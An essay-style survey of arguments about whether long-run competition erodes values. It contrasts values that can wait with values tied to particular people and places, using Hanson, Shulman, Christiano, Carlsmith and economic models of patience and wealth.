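# Values that can wait and values tied to existing people, places and cultures

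## The claim that competition erodes values, and the reply that values can wait

Writers on the long-term future disagree about whether competition erodes people's values. They imagine families, firms, states or AI systems competing over a very long time for land, energy, matter and eventually other star systems. Some competitors put all their resources into growth. Others spend some of theirs on other goals, such as a just society or the survival of a particular forest. If those who spend on other goals grow more slowly, the rest will eventually own nearly everything, and hardly anyone with power will still care about justice or the forest.

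The usual reply to the claim that competition erodes values is that people can wait to use resources on their values. Someone who wants the far future to contain many happy lives can gather resources for a million years exactly as someone who values only expansion would, and create the happy lives at the end. Waiting works much less well for someone who wants her grandmother to stay alive, because keeping her alive takes resources throughout that time.

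### The dream time

One influential version of the erosion claim is Robin Hanson's *This is the Dream Time* (2009). Hanson, an economist, takes his title from the Aboriginal Australian idea of a mythic time whose events set the laws for everything after. Behaviour is adaptive when it helps people survive and leave descendants. Hanson thinks our foraging ancestors mostly behaved adaptively, despite their odd beliefs, and that our distant descendants will do so again. He places between them a short, rich period in which people can act on values that don't help them survive, and still survive. Wealth makes this possible, because a rich person can give away food on principle and hardly notice, while a person near starvation may die of it.

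On his account, the cushion lasts only while income grows faster than population. Income that doubled once a century would grow by a factor of about 10^3000 in a million years, and the galaxy holds only some 10^70 atoms, so growth in income per head must eventually stop. Population can go on growing. Most people in rich countries have few children, but some groups (Hanson names Hutterites, Hmong and Mormons) have many, and such groups eventually make up most of the population. Income per head then falls towards subsistence, where nobody can afford expensive principles.

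The arithmetic is hard to dispute. The predicted fall to subsistence is more doubtful, because it requires that people stay free to have as many children as they like for a very long time. Hanson makes an exception for a future with strong central controls. A reader who commented on the essay thought such controls likely, because rulers would restrict reproduction wherever it began to cause them trouble.

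Hanson has since shifted his emphasis. Looking back fifteen years later, in *dreamtime drift*, he wrote that the subject of delusion had distracted him, and that he had not thought much about how painful a return of selection might be. In an interview for The Generalist's *Modern Meditations* (2025) he described the dream time as an era "undisciplined by selective pressures". Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures once competed with one another, he said, whereas a single rich world culture now has few rivals to test it and drifts. (He has also predicted, in *On Evolved Values*, that our descendants will end up simply valuing more descendants.)

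### Futures that nobody chose

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, written at the Center for the Governance of AI, Guive Assadi offers a more careful term. He calls a future *evolutionary* if competition between actors pushes the world in a direction that almost none of them would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad. A bargain among the powerful that fully satisfies none of them doesn't count as evolutionary, because they still chose it.

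His historical case is the spread of farming. Farming produced more food from a piece of land than hunting and gathering did, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights over land. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming. After thousands of years nearly everyone farmed, although early farmers ate worse and were sicker than foragers. Jared Diamond called the adoption of farming the worst mistake in human history. Assadi replies that it wasn't a mistake, because nobody decided on it.

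Assadi gives two reasons why so many uncompetitive customs flourish today. The first, which is Hanson's, is that people now live far above subsistence, though perhaps only for an interlude. The second is that technology currently changes so fast that selection cannot sort out which institutions suit one level of it before the next arrives. If technology ever levels off, the sorting can resume. Assadi sees three things that could in principle stop it: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or an advantage for defenders so large that a community can safely ignore its rivals.

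Some people doubt that harsh competition strips values away. Beren Millidge made that case in December 2025, in a talk published as *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*. He pointed out that plankton compete about as fiercely as anything alive, and the result is enormous variety, with no super-plankton that has killed off the rest. Human kindness also came out of fierce competition, because cooperative groups beat loners. For this to happen, Millidge says, contestants need roughly equal power, repeated dealings and a memory for who cheated, and they must lack the computing power to work out, case by case, when cheating would benefit them.

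If AI systems meet all those conditions, competition would preserve the values that help a group compete. But the argument gives no reason to expect that a fondness for one valley, or for a language with four hundred speakers, would survive.

### Compete first, spend later

According to the reply that values can wait, selection may be ruthless, but it acts on what contestants want only through what they do. Two contestants of equal size who behave identically for a million years should therefore fare about equally well, even if they have very different plans for the year after that.

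Humans have never been good at this kind of patience, partly because they die and their heirs want other things. AI might be better at it. If an AI keeps the goals its owner gave it, it can earn, build and defend as single-mindedly as any rival's AI, then hand over the proceeds once the contest ends. It is a large assumption that the AI will keep those goals, though Assadi thinks error correction and copying might make this possible.

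Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), stated the idea more exactly in 2019. His *strategy-stealing assumption* is that for any strategy an AI with alien goals could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that wins them a similar amount of *flexible influence*. Influence is flexible when its holders can decide later what to do with it. Money is the plainest example. The humans' AI can make the same investments as the alien one, and the humans keep the profits. More generally, whatever strategy one group uses to gain long-run influence, a group of similar size with other values can copy with similar success. The term "stealing" comes from game theory, and means working out what the opponent's best strategy would be and playing it, without any spying.

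The condition about size matters. Suppose an AI with alien goals controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the rest. The humans can divide into 99 groups, each as large and as capable as the AI, so by symmetry they should end up with about 99% of whatever is at stake. Christiano took the symmetry argument from Jessica Taylor. He regarded the strategy-stealing assumption as only a plausible default and listed eleven ways it could fail.

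The reply also works only if the contest ends, or at least calms down. An owner who stops growing and starts spending while rivals are still expanding faces Hanson's predicament, only later. Spending could become safe once every owner has claimed some territory, if defenders have a strong advantage, or once the parties reach a settlement they can enforce. Assadi, crediting Lukas Finnveden, notes that the problem returns each time a civilisation from one planet meets one from another.

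If a band of Assadi's foragers had seen the farmers coming, they might have resolved to farm for a thousand years, win the land, and then go back to gathering. But their great-grandchildren would have been farmers who wanted what farmers want. An AI with fixed goals might avoid that problem. But foraging was also a practice that people kept going by doing it and showing their children how, and a thousand years without it would have ended it. Their descendants might have invented a new way of gathering food on the land they had won, but the old way would still have died out.

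### The guard and the children

In a July 2025 public talk on whether goodness can compete, Joe Carlsmith distinguished between labour, the values that direct the labour, and the thing valued. In his example, a parent hires a security guard to protect the children while they sleep. The guard does the labour, the parent's care for the children directs it, and the children are the thing valued.

Carlsmith first uses the distinction to make a fairly hopeful point. He thinks that in the long run human labour will not be able to compete with AI labour at almost anything, and that people who count on a lasting demand for human priests and poets should face that. But human values might still be competitive if AI systems do the work towards ends set by those values. He finds this picture alien and thinks it has many problems, but he grants it for the sake of argument. On this picture, the clearest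 illustration of the strategy-stealing assumption is a utilitarian competing with a paperclip maximiser, the stock imaginary AI that wants only to make paperclips. Both gather resources in exactly the same way until the end, when the utilitarian makes happy minds and the maximiser makes paperclips.

If the parent's guard is replaced with a machine that is cheaper and more alert than any human, the labour becomes competitive and the parent's values stay the same, but the children are as fragile as before. They still need food, air and a house safe from bombs, and a rival without children can spend what these cost on more machines. Carlsmith counts this among the ways strategy-stealing can fail. Good values may carry what he calls a unique vulnerability, the need to protect frail biological humans.

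The loss that remains after the machine has taken over from the guard is an *expansion tax*. An owner's expansion tax is the growth, or the final share of all resources, that the owner loses because of the owner's values, compared with a rival that only expands. It excludes losses from bad luck or incompetence, as well as the extra resources needed to get an AI to pursue the intended goal at all, which people in AI safety call an alignment tax. Carlsmith distinguishes the alignment tax from losses that come from the content of the values, and the expansion tax includes only those losses.

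Timing makes a large difference to the size of the tax. Take two owners who each start with 100 units of wealth and earn 5% a year. One reinvests everything. The other pays out 1 unit at the end of each year to keep some valued thing going. After a century the reinvestor has about 13,150 units and the other has about 10,540. The second owner spent 100 units and is roughly 2,610 behind, because each unit also took with it the growth it would have earned. Had that owner been able to put off the entire 100 units until the last day, the gap would have been 100. (The 5% is invented, and Hanson's arithmetic rules out earning it for ever, but early spending costs more than late spending at any positive rate of growth.)

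If caring for something slows an owner's growth, the owner can always neglect it. Parents who abandon their children can expand as fast as anybody. It therefore helps to distinguish an owner's *share*, the fraction of all resources the owner ends up with, from the owner's *fulfilment*, how far the world satisfies the owner's values. The strategy-stealing assumption concerns only share, so it doesn't account for what happens to the children.

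### Two properties that are easy to confuse

How much a value disadvantages its holder in competition depends largely on two properties. A value is *deferrable* if its holder can satisfy it as well later as now. It is *fungible* if any sufficient resources, or any instance of the right kind, will satisfy it. A value can have one property without the other, but they are easy to conflate because the standard example, many happy lives in the far future, has both.

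| | Fungible | Not fungible |
|---|---|---|
| **Deferrable** | Happy lives in the far future | A stored embryo; a sealed archive |
| **Not deferrable** | Relieving someone's hunger today, whoever it is | A living person; a living forest |

Some values tied to a particular thing can still wait. Parents may want one frozen embryo and no other, but a freezer can preserve it while they attend to other things. Similarly, someone who wants a sealed archive to be read someday can keep it in a vault. Waiting in these cases takes some upkeep and carries some risk. The freezer needs power, the vault needs a lock, and a single fire could destroy the contents of either, whereas an investor with holdings in ten thousand places can lose several of them without much harm.

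Someone who wants to relieve hunger today, no matter whose, isn't trying to protect any particular person or thing. But this value still can't wait, because a fortune in the year 3000 can't feed anyone who is hungry today. A donor who wants to prevent as much hunger as possible, at whatever date, holds a different value, which can be deferred. People who give to charity may not know which of the two they hold, since they have rarely had to choose.

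A living person cannot wait or be replaced by another, and neither can a forest for someone who loves that particular forest. Such values are *tied*, meaning that their object is a particular existing being, place, practice or thing. The embryo's parents and the archive's owner also have tied values, but a freezer takes few resources to run. A person or a forest needs far more *upkeep*, which is whatever an owner must spend continuously to keep the valued thing in existence. That spending starts at once, when each unit spent reduces later growth the most.

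Only the happy lives remain, and even their case needs checking. Carl Shulman has calculated that a civilisation spreading through space would give up very little by wanting happy lives, while Carlsmith worries about "locusts", rivals that would burn whole galaxies for a little extra speed. If Shulman is right, why does a civilisation give up so little only when its values have both properties?

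## How a value that can wait keeps pace with a rival that only expands

In 2012, Carl Shulman, who writes about AI and the long-term future, compared two imaginary civilisations. They start spreading through space at about the same time and near each other, and nobody else lives in the part of the universe they can reach. The *Eudaimonians* want to turn star systems into great numbers of people leading rich, happy lives. The *Locusts* only want to extend their territory as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would compete almost exactly as well as the Locusts.

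He was responding to a worry in Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). The paper models colonists who send a "seed" to a star or another resource-rich spot, which Hanson calls an oasis. The seed grows into a colony, which launches more seeds. Nobody can enforce a claim to an oasis before reaching it, so the first to land owns it. After enough generations, everyone at the front is moving at the highest sustainable speed, because anyone slower has dropped behind. At the front, only one of the seeds a colony launches survives on average to found another. If wanting happy lives slows colonists even slightly, then in this model those who want them eventually disappear from the front.

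Shulman doesn't dispute that selection favours the fastest. He disputes that the Eudaimonians need to be noticeably slower.

### What the instruction weighs

The Eudaimonians plan to do whatever the Locusts do. They build the same self-replicating probes, launch them at the same speed, and use each new star to build more. They start making happy people only after reaching the most distant galaxies they can. Until then, their probes differ physically from the Locusts' only in carrying an instruction about what to do at the end.

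A probe that can cross space and build an industry when it lands needs an AI, star charts and a huge technical library. Shulman guesses that these would fill many exabytes, and that the instruction to pursue a value later might add one part in a billion. A billionth of one exabyte is a gigabyte, enough for roughly a thousand long novels. The instruction could be much shorter if it only told the probe to obey later orders that travel behind the frontier, but the plan would then depend on somebody still wanting to send them.

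Engines, fuel, shielding and factory equipment probably far outweigh the memory, so Shulman supposes that the extra data might slow the probe by a trillionth. Once the Locusts had covered 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, which is less than four days' travel at close to the speed of light.

These numbers are illustrative, but the argument would hold even if they were fairly far off. If the probes consisted only of memory and lost speed in proportion to the added weight, the Eudaimonians would lose a billionth of their speed and arrive ten years late. Only one probe can be first to a given galaxy, so between otherwise identical probes even a four-day lag would decide every race. But real probes would hit meteorites, pass exploding stars and face uneven gaps between stopping places, and Shulman expects this variation to affect arrival times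 far more than the lag would.

The plan takes so few resources because the Eudaimonians' value is both deferrable and fungible. They devote nothing to happy lives along the way because those lives can wait, and they carry no cargo because any matter will do. The parents of a frozen embryo can also wait, but they have to ship the freezer or leave somebody to guard it. A civilisation that wanted to relieve hunger wherever it arose would have nothing in particular to carry or guard, but it would have to provide food throughout the race.

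### When the waiting can stop

A speed penalty of one trillionth would barely matter, because the expansion of space carries distant galaxies out of reach. *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) puts the limit for something travelling at the speed of light at about 4.7 billion parsecs, or some 15 billion light years. Shulman imagines the two civilisations starting ten light years apart. With that penalty, the slower one would fall ten light years behind only after travelling ten trillion light years, which is far beyond the limit. If there were no limit, the faster probes would eventually surround the slower ones and take nearly everything beyond.

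The Eudaimonians must also be patient. Hanson, commenting on Shulman's post, agreed that patient competitors could end up with a large part of the resources the race left unburned, but thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. The program must still stay the same through billions of years of copying, which error-correcting codes make plausible.

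A population whose values can wait may not have to wait until the race to expand is over. *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) considers oases that the front passed long ago. A colony far enough behind the front can do almost nothing to help the colonists there, because nothing travels faster than light. Hanson thinks a population could use a tiny fraction of its resources at such oases to leave settlers behind and still stay competitive at the front for a long time, because selection against doing so is weak. The settlers then fill the region, and its mix of values depends on which populations passed through and left settlers.

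So the contest can end in one region while it continues in another, and if Locusts strip an oasis of the resources that are easiest to use and then all move on, any Eudaimonians who settle nearby will be left with the rest. Hanson says that a region where every colonist thought only of the race would be like land after a wildfire, where the kindling has turned to ash but the slow-burning trunks are still standing.

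Shulman's remaining condition is that the racers don't burn nearly all their resources. Colonists might, for example, take apart whole solar systems to build rockets with a one in ten trillion chance of catching up with the front. Shulman accepts that the Eudaimonians would do some of this too, wherever it noticeably sped them up, because more territory would eventually mean more happy lives. But as the reachable universe fills, there is less territory left to claim, and the Eudaimonians would have no reason to burn the last places they settled.

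Even a very fast race would use little energy compared with the resources the probes can reach. Sandberg assumes that a mature civilisation can turn matter into energy perfectly. If it makes a fraction f of its resources into probes and uses the rest to launch them, the probes travel at √(1 − f²) times the speed of light. Using half the resources as fuel gives 87% of light speed, and using nine-tenths gives 99.5%. Much higher speeds take much more energy for each probe, but small differences in speed matter over billions of light years.

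Sandberg works out an extreme case, in which the probes go so fast that the faint radiation filling space starts to produce particles when it hits them. By his scaling, fuelling them would take roughly the contents of a hundred million solar systems. The reachable universe has about 10^22 stars, so the fuel would be about one part in 10^14 of its contents.

This supports Shulman's argument, because it suggests that the Eudaimonians could match the Locusts' speed and still have nearly everything left. But it doesn't completely rule out waste. Sandberg notes that a civilisation could use up any amount of matter by launching more and more probes. Two rivals already at top speed might do this, treating each probe as a lottery ticket.

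### Three ways of spending

Shulman's Eudaimonians spend nothing on their values before the end. Most owners spend something sooner, and how far they fall behind a rival that only expands depends on whether their spending grows with their wealth. The simple model below is this reference's own. An owner starts with wealth W0, earns a return r each year, and reinvests what it doesn't spend. A rival starts with the same wealth and reinvests everything, so after T years it has W0·e^(rT).

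An owner who defers all spending has W0·e^(rT) as well. It loses nothing to the rival, whatever it buys on the last day.

Suppose the owner spends a fraction c of its wealth every year, like a church that gives away 1% of its endowment. Its wealth grows at r − c, and after T years it has e^(−cT) times as much as the rival. This ratio doesn't depend on the return r, so a church with excellent investments falls behind its rival just as quickly as one with poor investments. The ratio goes to zero over time for any c above zero, which is why Shulman needs the race to be finite. At 1% a year, the church has lost 63% relative to its rival after a century and over 99% after five centuries. At a trillionth a year, it would have lost only 1% after ten billion years.

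Suppose instead that the owner pays a fixed upkeep of u units a year, however rich it becomes. Its wealth W then changes at the rate rW − u, and after T years it has

(W0 − u/r)·e^(rT) + u/r.

Over a long race the last term becomes negligible, and the owner has about 1 − u/(r·W0) times as much as the rival. An endowment of u/r would earn enough to pay the upkeep forever, so the result is the same as if the owner had set that amount aside on the first day and raced with the rest.

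With W0 = 100, a return of 10% and an upkeep of 1 unit, the endowment is 10 units. The owner therefore ends up 10% behind, and it stays 10% behind however long the race goes on. Most of the loss comes early: about 6% in the first ten years, and nearly all the rest by the fiftieth. (The owner in the earlier example, who earned 5% and paid 1 unit a year, would have needed an endowment of 20, and duly ended up about a fifth behind.)

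| Spending, with W0 = 100 and a 10% return | Wealth relative to the rival after 100 years | After 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| All deferred to the end | 100% | 100% |
| Fixed upkeep of 1 unit a year | 90% | 90% |
| 1% of wealth every year | 37% | under 1% |

The church and the owner with fixed upkeep each spend about 1 unit in the first year, but a century later the church spends about 8,100 units a year while the other owner still spends 1.

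A value tied to one forest can't wait, so its holder pays an expansion tax. But the forest's size is limited, and once its owner has paid for rangers and fire breaks, there may be nothing more to buy for it. A wish to relieve as much present hunger as possible isn't tied to anyone in particular, yet it can absorb a percentage of any fortune for as long as people are hungry. In a long enough race, relieving hunger costs far more than protecting the forest.

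### The same upkeep for a poor owner and a rich one

The tax from fixed upkeep is u/(r·W0), so it is inversely proportional to the owner's starting wealth. Suppose the forest's upkeep is 1 unit a year and the return is 10%. An owner who starts with 10,000 units loses 0.1% of its final wealth to the forest. One who starts with 100 loses 10%, and one who starts with 20 loses half.

An owner who starts with 10 units earns exactly 1 unit a year and spends all of it on the forest. It can do this forever, but its wealth never grows, while the rival's doubles about every seven years. An owner who starts with 9 units is slightly short in the first year and has to sell some capital, which leaves it shorter still in the second. After 23 years it runs out of money and can no longer pay for the forest. In general, an owner eventually runs out of money if the yearly upkeep, u, is more than the first year's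 return on its starting wealth, r·W0.

An owner with 100 units could escape most of the tax by waiting. After 23 years of pure growth it would have about 1,000 units, and starting to pay upkeep then would take only about 1% of its final wealth instead of 10%. The parents of the frozen embryo can do something close to this, but a living forest left unprotected for 23 years may be a cattle ranch by then. The forest's owner has to pay during the years when each unit is hardest to spare, so a tied value is expensive for someone who is still poor. A civilisation that already owned a thousand stars would barely notice the expense of the same forest.

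The model leaves out a good deal, including the fact that growth has to stop eventually. If growth stopped after a century in the example with 100 units, the owner with the forest would have about 1.98 million units and would still owe 1 a year. The owner could cover this for nearly two million years without earning more. If growth stopped after a decade, the owner would have about 255 units, enough for only about 255 years.

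Upkeep may also rise. If it grows at a steady rate g below r, the long-run tax becomes u/((r − g)·W0). The owner of 100 units then loses 20% if g is 5%, and everything if g is 9%. So the loss stays near 10% only if the forest's upkeep grows much more slowly than the economy.

A more worrying simplification is that the model measures only wealth, and an owner with 10% less wealth might end up with far more than 10% less territory. Sandberg considers two groups that set out from the same place with the same technology and can observe each other. The richer group can send the same probes to the same destinations and use its extra energy to make them faster, so it arrives first everywhere and the poorer group gets nothing. In that kind of race, the owner of the forest would gain no more territory than if it had spent all its wealth.

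Dust and radiation weaken this result by setting a practical top speed. Once both groups reach it, extra fuel gives no further lead. The richer group can still launch more probes, but this only improves its odds, so the poorer group should win a share closer to its share of the wealth. Secrecy also helps the poorer group, since its rival can't commit more resources to beat a launch it doesn't know about. I expect a civilisation's starting wealth to matter a lot in a short race between neighbours and less in one that runs for billions of years at top speed, but nobody has worked this out in detail.

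### Rivals who want to burn things

Shulman's argument assumes that the Eudaimonians can copy every useful thing the Locusts do and still have something left. Carlsmith thinks this assumption could fail. Suppose the best move on reaching a new galaxy is to burn all of it to get to the next one 1% faster. The Locusts would do this, but the Eudaimonians could match their speed only by burning the galaxies they want people to live in.

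A paperclip maximiser would have the same problem, because it needs the galaxy for paperclips. It would therefore be glad to sign a treaty against burning galaxies, which could benefit both it and the Eudaimonians. The Locusts in Carlsmith's version have no reason to sign, since they like burning resources for its own sake. They also like building weapons, so an arms treaty would fail too.

In a simple invented example, two owners each hold half of a galaxy worth 100 units and compete for a second galaxy of the same size. They divide the second galaxy in proportion to how many units each burns. The Locust burns all 50 of its units. The Eudaimonian wants to end with as many unburned units as possible, and its best choice is to burn about 21. It keeps about 29 units at home and wins about 29 from the new galaxy, for a total of about 59, while the Locust wins the other 71. If the Eudaimonian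 also burned all 50 of its units, it would win half the new galaxy and finish with only 50.

In this contest, the Eudaimonian can match the Locust's share or have more to spend on happy lives, but not both. Two Eudaimonians would each burn 25 units and finish with 75, but if they agreed to burn nothing, each would finish with 100.

The contest assumes that burning more always wins more, but physical limits may prevent this. A probe already travelling at 99.5% of light speed can't go 1% faster, however much its owner burns. If Sandberg is right that even extreme speeds need only a tiny part of the reachable universe, the Eudaimonians can copy the Locusts' launches while burning very little. The objection then holds only if the Locusts can turn whole galaxies into an advantage some other way, most likely by sending vast numbers of extra probes.

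It also matters whether anyone will really have such values. Carlsmith calls his choice of rival "a little cheat-sy", because he searched all possible value systems for one that places intrinsic value on the very thing others would agree to avoid. He sees some hope that real competition might never produce it. But he also thinks that owners who come to value power and growth for their own sake may have an advantage over owners who value them only as means. If so, competition would gradually produce something more like a Locust, even if nobody intended it.

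### Raids on settled territory

So far the Locusts have been racing for empty galaxies, but they might also attack galaxies that others have settled. That would be worse for the Eudaimonians, because they would have to keep devoting resources to defence after the race was over. Most published replies to Carlsmith concern the danger of attack.

One commenter on the talk put the chance that defenders have the advantage in space at about 80%. In that case, whoever reached a galaxy first could hold it with few resources. The commenter estimated that leaving the Locusts entirely alone would lose about 20% of the value of the future in expectation, which treats the remaining cases as a near-total loss. The commenter agreed that serious precautions would be needed if defence turned out to be weaker, or while people still didn't know. In the talk, Carlsmith sounded surprised by how often people tell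 him they are confident that defenders would win.

The basic argument that defenders have the advantage is that attackers must cross enormous distances. Hanson expects that conquering even a moderately developed oasis would use far more resources than the invader would gain. Sandberg adds that a losing defender could destroy its own resources before the invader seized them, leaving the invader with a net loss. He notes that this threat works only on invaders who want the resources. It might deter Shulman's Locusts, who want to expand, but not Carlsmith's, who would be pleased to see everything burn.

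In a talk for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin goes through Millidge's analysis of a war between the Milky Way and the neighbouring Andromeda galaxy. A missile launched from Andromeda at 90% of the speed of light could give up to 250,000 years' warning, and the defender could make it miss with a small push sideways. A laser beam would arrive without warning, but by then the information used to aim it would be five million years out of date. Wiblin concludes that whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it, and that wars won't waste much. His exception is an attacker who values the other side's destruction for its own sake.

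The essay *Colder Wars* argues the opposite, that mutual deterrence will not work in space and pre-emptive strikes are almost guaranteed. The disagreement may be partly about timing. The defender in Wiblin's account is a mature civilisation that has spread through a whole galaxy and expects trouble, and he says that humanity, on one planet with a predictable orbit, is extremely exposed. A first strike could make sense against a young civilisation even if it would be hopeless against a mature one. Shulman's race starts with young civilisations, so the Eudaimonians could lose it in the first few thousand years for reasons unrelated to the weight of their instructions.

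Defending territory would not help against some dangers. The commenter who was optimistic about defence also raised vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy whatever it reached. If a small group could trigger it, the Eudaimonians would have to police everyone, everywhere, and holding a large share of the universe would not protect them.

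The Eudaimonians' best defence against ordinary attack is probably to avoid being where the enemy is aiming. Wiblin describes a civilisation that moves the hydrogen from its stars into billions of habitats on shifting, unpredictable orbits. This wastes some energy, but the Eudaimonians don't care which habitat a happy person lives in, so they could live this way indefinitely and replace lost habitats with others just as good.

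## Why patient owners gain share, and what others lose

The Eudaimonians keep up with the Locusts because they can wait. Most people, though, would rather spend some of their money this year than leave all of it to grow, and an owner who spends a steady percentage of their wealth falls further behind every year, as the church did. Over many generations, wealth and power should therefore shift towards the most patient owners.

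Christiano argued in 2013 that competition won't necessarily replace kindness with self-interest, because selection doesn't favour self-interest as such. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people and someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself have the same reasons to stay alive, gather resources and fend off attackers. Someone who mainly wants a comfortable life has much weaker reasons. Patient investors end up richer, and people who care about the distant future may have more children in order to shape it. So preferences about one's own near future should gradually lose influence. Christiano thought the long-term preferences that remained would look a lot like the moral views people already profess.

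Neil Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, objects that zealots and ultranationalists also care a lot about the far future. He models a population that starts with 1% benevolent planners and 0.2% fanatics, with everyone else short-sighted. The fanatics grow 20% faster than the planners. The planners rise to just over a fifth of the population, then decline as the fanatics overtake them. Crawford admits that a fanatical group is unlikely to keep such a lead forever. But his objection doesn't depend on the exact numbers, because selection for patience helps all patient people, including those with harmful aims.

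### Who ends up with the capital

Economists have worked out the part of Christiano's argument that concerns wealth. They measure impatience by a discount rate, the rate at which someone gives a satisfaction less weight the longer it is delayed. In the standard model of saving, which goes back to Frank Ramsey, households live forever and build up wealth when the return on capital exceeds their discount rate. According to Takashi Hayashi, if the return never changes, impatient households' wealth shrinks to nothing or to bare subsistence, while patient households' wealth grows without limit.

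Normally the return falls as capital builds up, because each extra machine adds less than the one before. Robert Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, worked out where such an economy can come to rest. Take three households with discount rates of 1%, 3% and 5%, and a return that starts at 6%. At first all three save, which pushes the return down. Once it drops below 5%, the least patient household starts to run down what it owns, and below 3% the next household does the same. The economy can come to rest only when the return is 1%, where the most patient household is content to hold what it has. That household then owns all the capital, and the other two live on their wages.

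Becker assumes that discount rates stay fixed, that households foresee future prices, and that nobody can borrow against future wages. The ban on borrowing protects impatient households, who would otherwise pledge their wages as well. But if Carlsmith is right that human labour will not be able to compete with AI labour, these households could end up with neither capital nor wages.

The most patient owners don't always end up with all the capital. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin (2025) add newcomers who arrive with no capital and whose welfare existing owners don't consider when they plan. Capital per head can then stay level only if existing owners keep getting richer, so the return on capital has to stay above the most patient owners' discount rate. At that higher return, slightly less patient owners may find saving worthwhile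 too, so several groups can own capital in the long run. Bouché and Pakhnin show that public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy to capital can lead to this outcome where the most patient would otherwise own everything.

### Patient traders with false beliefs

Becker's households know the future, but in Lawrence Blume and David Easley's 1992 model, traders disagree about it. The model, which they summarise in *Market Competition and Selection* (2007), shows that the market favours the trader whose share of total wealth has the highest expected growth rate. A trader who saves at the highest rate and spreads investments according to the true odds eventually owns all the wealth.

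Their later theorem, in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), covers traders who choose how much to save by weighing present against future satisfaction. Whether a trader survives depends only on patience and beliefs. For a simple repeated gamble, a trader's survival index is

ln β − Σ p·ln(p/q),

where β is the weight the trader gives next year's satisfaction relative to this year's, p is the true probability of each outcome, and q is the probability the trader assigns to it. The sum is zero for someone whose beliefs are correct and grows as beliefs get worse. Only traders with the highest index keep any wealth in the long run.

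Suppose the outcome each year depends on a fair coin. Ann knows the coin is fair and has a β of 0.97. Bob is more patient, with a β of 0.98, but thinks heads will come up 60% of the time. Ann's index is about −0.030 and Bob's is about −0.041, so Bob eventually loses everything to Ann. If Ann's β were 0.95, her index would be about −0.051 and she would eventually lose everything to Bob. How much they dislike risk doesn't change either result.

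Bob loses because he keeps trading Ann claims on futures he thinks won't happen for claims on futures in which the coin lands heads more often than it really will. The theorem requires complete markets, in which people can trade a claim on every possible event at every date, and a total supply of goods that stays within fixed limits. It applies only loosely to Shulman's race, because nobody sells insurance against events in Andromeda and a civilisation in the middle of the race is still growing.

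When markets are incomplete, traders can lose their wealth even if they make the best choices available to them. Blume and Easley describe optimists who bid up asset prices until rational traders prefer to consume more now and save less.

None of these models includes things that need upkeep now, such as a forest. An owner with a discount rate of zero who wants to preserve a forest still has to pay rangers this year, and a monk who wants his order to guard a shrine forever still has to mend the roof. Such people are patient, but they can't defer spending on what they love. If their upkeep costs are fixed, though, selection should work against them much less strongly than against people who spend a percentage of their wealth.

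### How patient did evolution make us?

If selection favours patience, humans should already have plenty of it. Hansson and Stuart (1990), in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, modelled a population that grows until its environment can support no more people. In their model, selection favours people who act as if they gave equal weight to every generation's wellbeing. These people follow the "golden rule" of saving, which gives the highest consumption that can be sustained across generations.

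Jason Collins points out in *Natural selection and saving* (2013) that people in rich Western countries save far less than this. One possible explanation is that Hansson and Stuart equate consumption with reproductive success, an assumption Collins discusses in *Consumption and fitness* (2011). That assumption is hard to reconcile with rich countries where people consume a great deal and have few children.

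The anthropologist Alan Rogers suggested in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994) that sexual reproduction is another source of impatience. He considers a mother who can give up some food now so that her daughter has more a generation later, when the daughter will be as old as the mother is today. He assumes that an extra meal would do the daughter as much good then as it would do the mother now. But a rare gene in the mother has only a one-half chance of being in the daughter, so a gene that inclines mothers to make this sacrifice will spread only if the daughter gains more than twice what the mother gives up.

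If the population grows at a rate p, the daughter has to gain more than 2e^(pT) times as much, where T is the length of a generation, because each birth counts for less in a larger population. An investment at interest rate i grows by a factor of e^(iT) over the same time. Setting the two equal gives

i = (ln 2)/T + p.

Population growth was close to zero for most of human history. With a generation of 29 years, the formula gives an interest rate of about 2.4% a year. Rogers rounds this to 2% and finds it reasonably close to real long-term rates. He also predicts that young adults will be less patient than their elders. By his estimates, a 20-year-old woman should value a benefit she will receive at 40 about half as much as the same benefit now.

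The 2 in the formula comes from relatedness, which is one half between mother and daughter. Between an organism and its exact copy, relatedness is 1, so ln 2 becomes ln 1, or zero, leaving only population growth. On Rogers's account, a benefit to descendants ten generations away counts for about a thousandth of the same benefit today, whereas in a line of exact copies it would count in full.

In *Evolved Preferences*, a mailing list message, Hanson (1997) expected this to matter more as people find ways other than sex to pass on information. He wrote that the longer time horizon of asexual reproduction should then win out, giving us a future of "very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians".

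Robson and Szentes (2008), in a comment also titled *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, identify two problems with Rogers's derivation. A mother of 20 can save for her newborn's twentieth birthday, and a mother of 30 for her newborn's thirtieth. Rogers's reasoning gives an interest rate of 3.5% in the first case and 2.3% in the second. One market can't offer both rates, so most such mothers would save nothing for that birthday, and the formula works only if they save something. Rogers also used a measure of a child's reproductive prospects that treats all children alike, although a daughter who receives resources has better prospects than a sister who doesn't. In Robson and Szentes's example, this mistake makes the predicted saving too low.

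*The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference* (Robson, Szentes and Iantchev, 2012) later cast doubt on the link between sex and impatience. In its basic model, people should discount the future at the death rate plus the rate of population growth. Adding sexual reproduction does lead parents to favour their own survival over their children's. But parents who look after themselves live longer, and people who expect to live longer have more reason to wait, so sex may make people more patient.

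This weakens Hanson's inference, because copying might remove the factor of one half without making anyone more patient. Low mortality seems a better reason to expect patience from AI systems, since a program with good backups may face almost no risk of death. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, still derive human time preference from survival and population growth, and add that it may adjust to people's environment.

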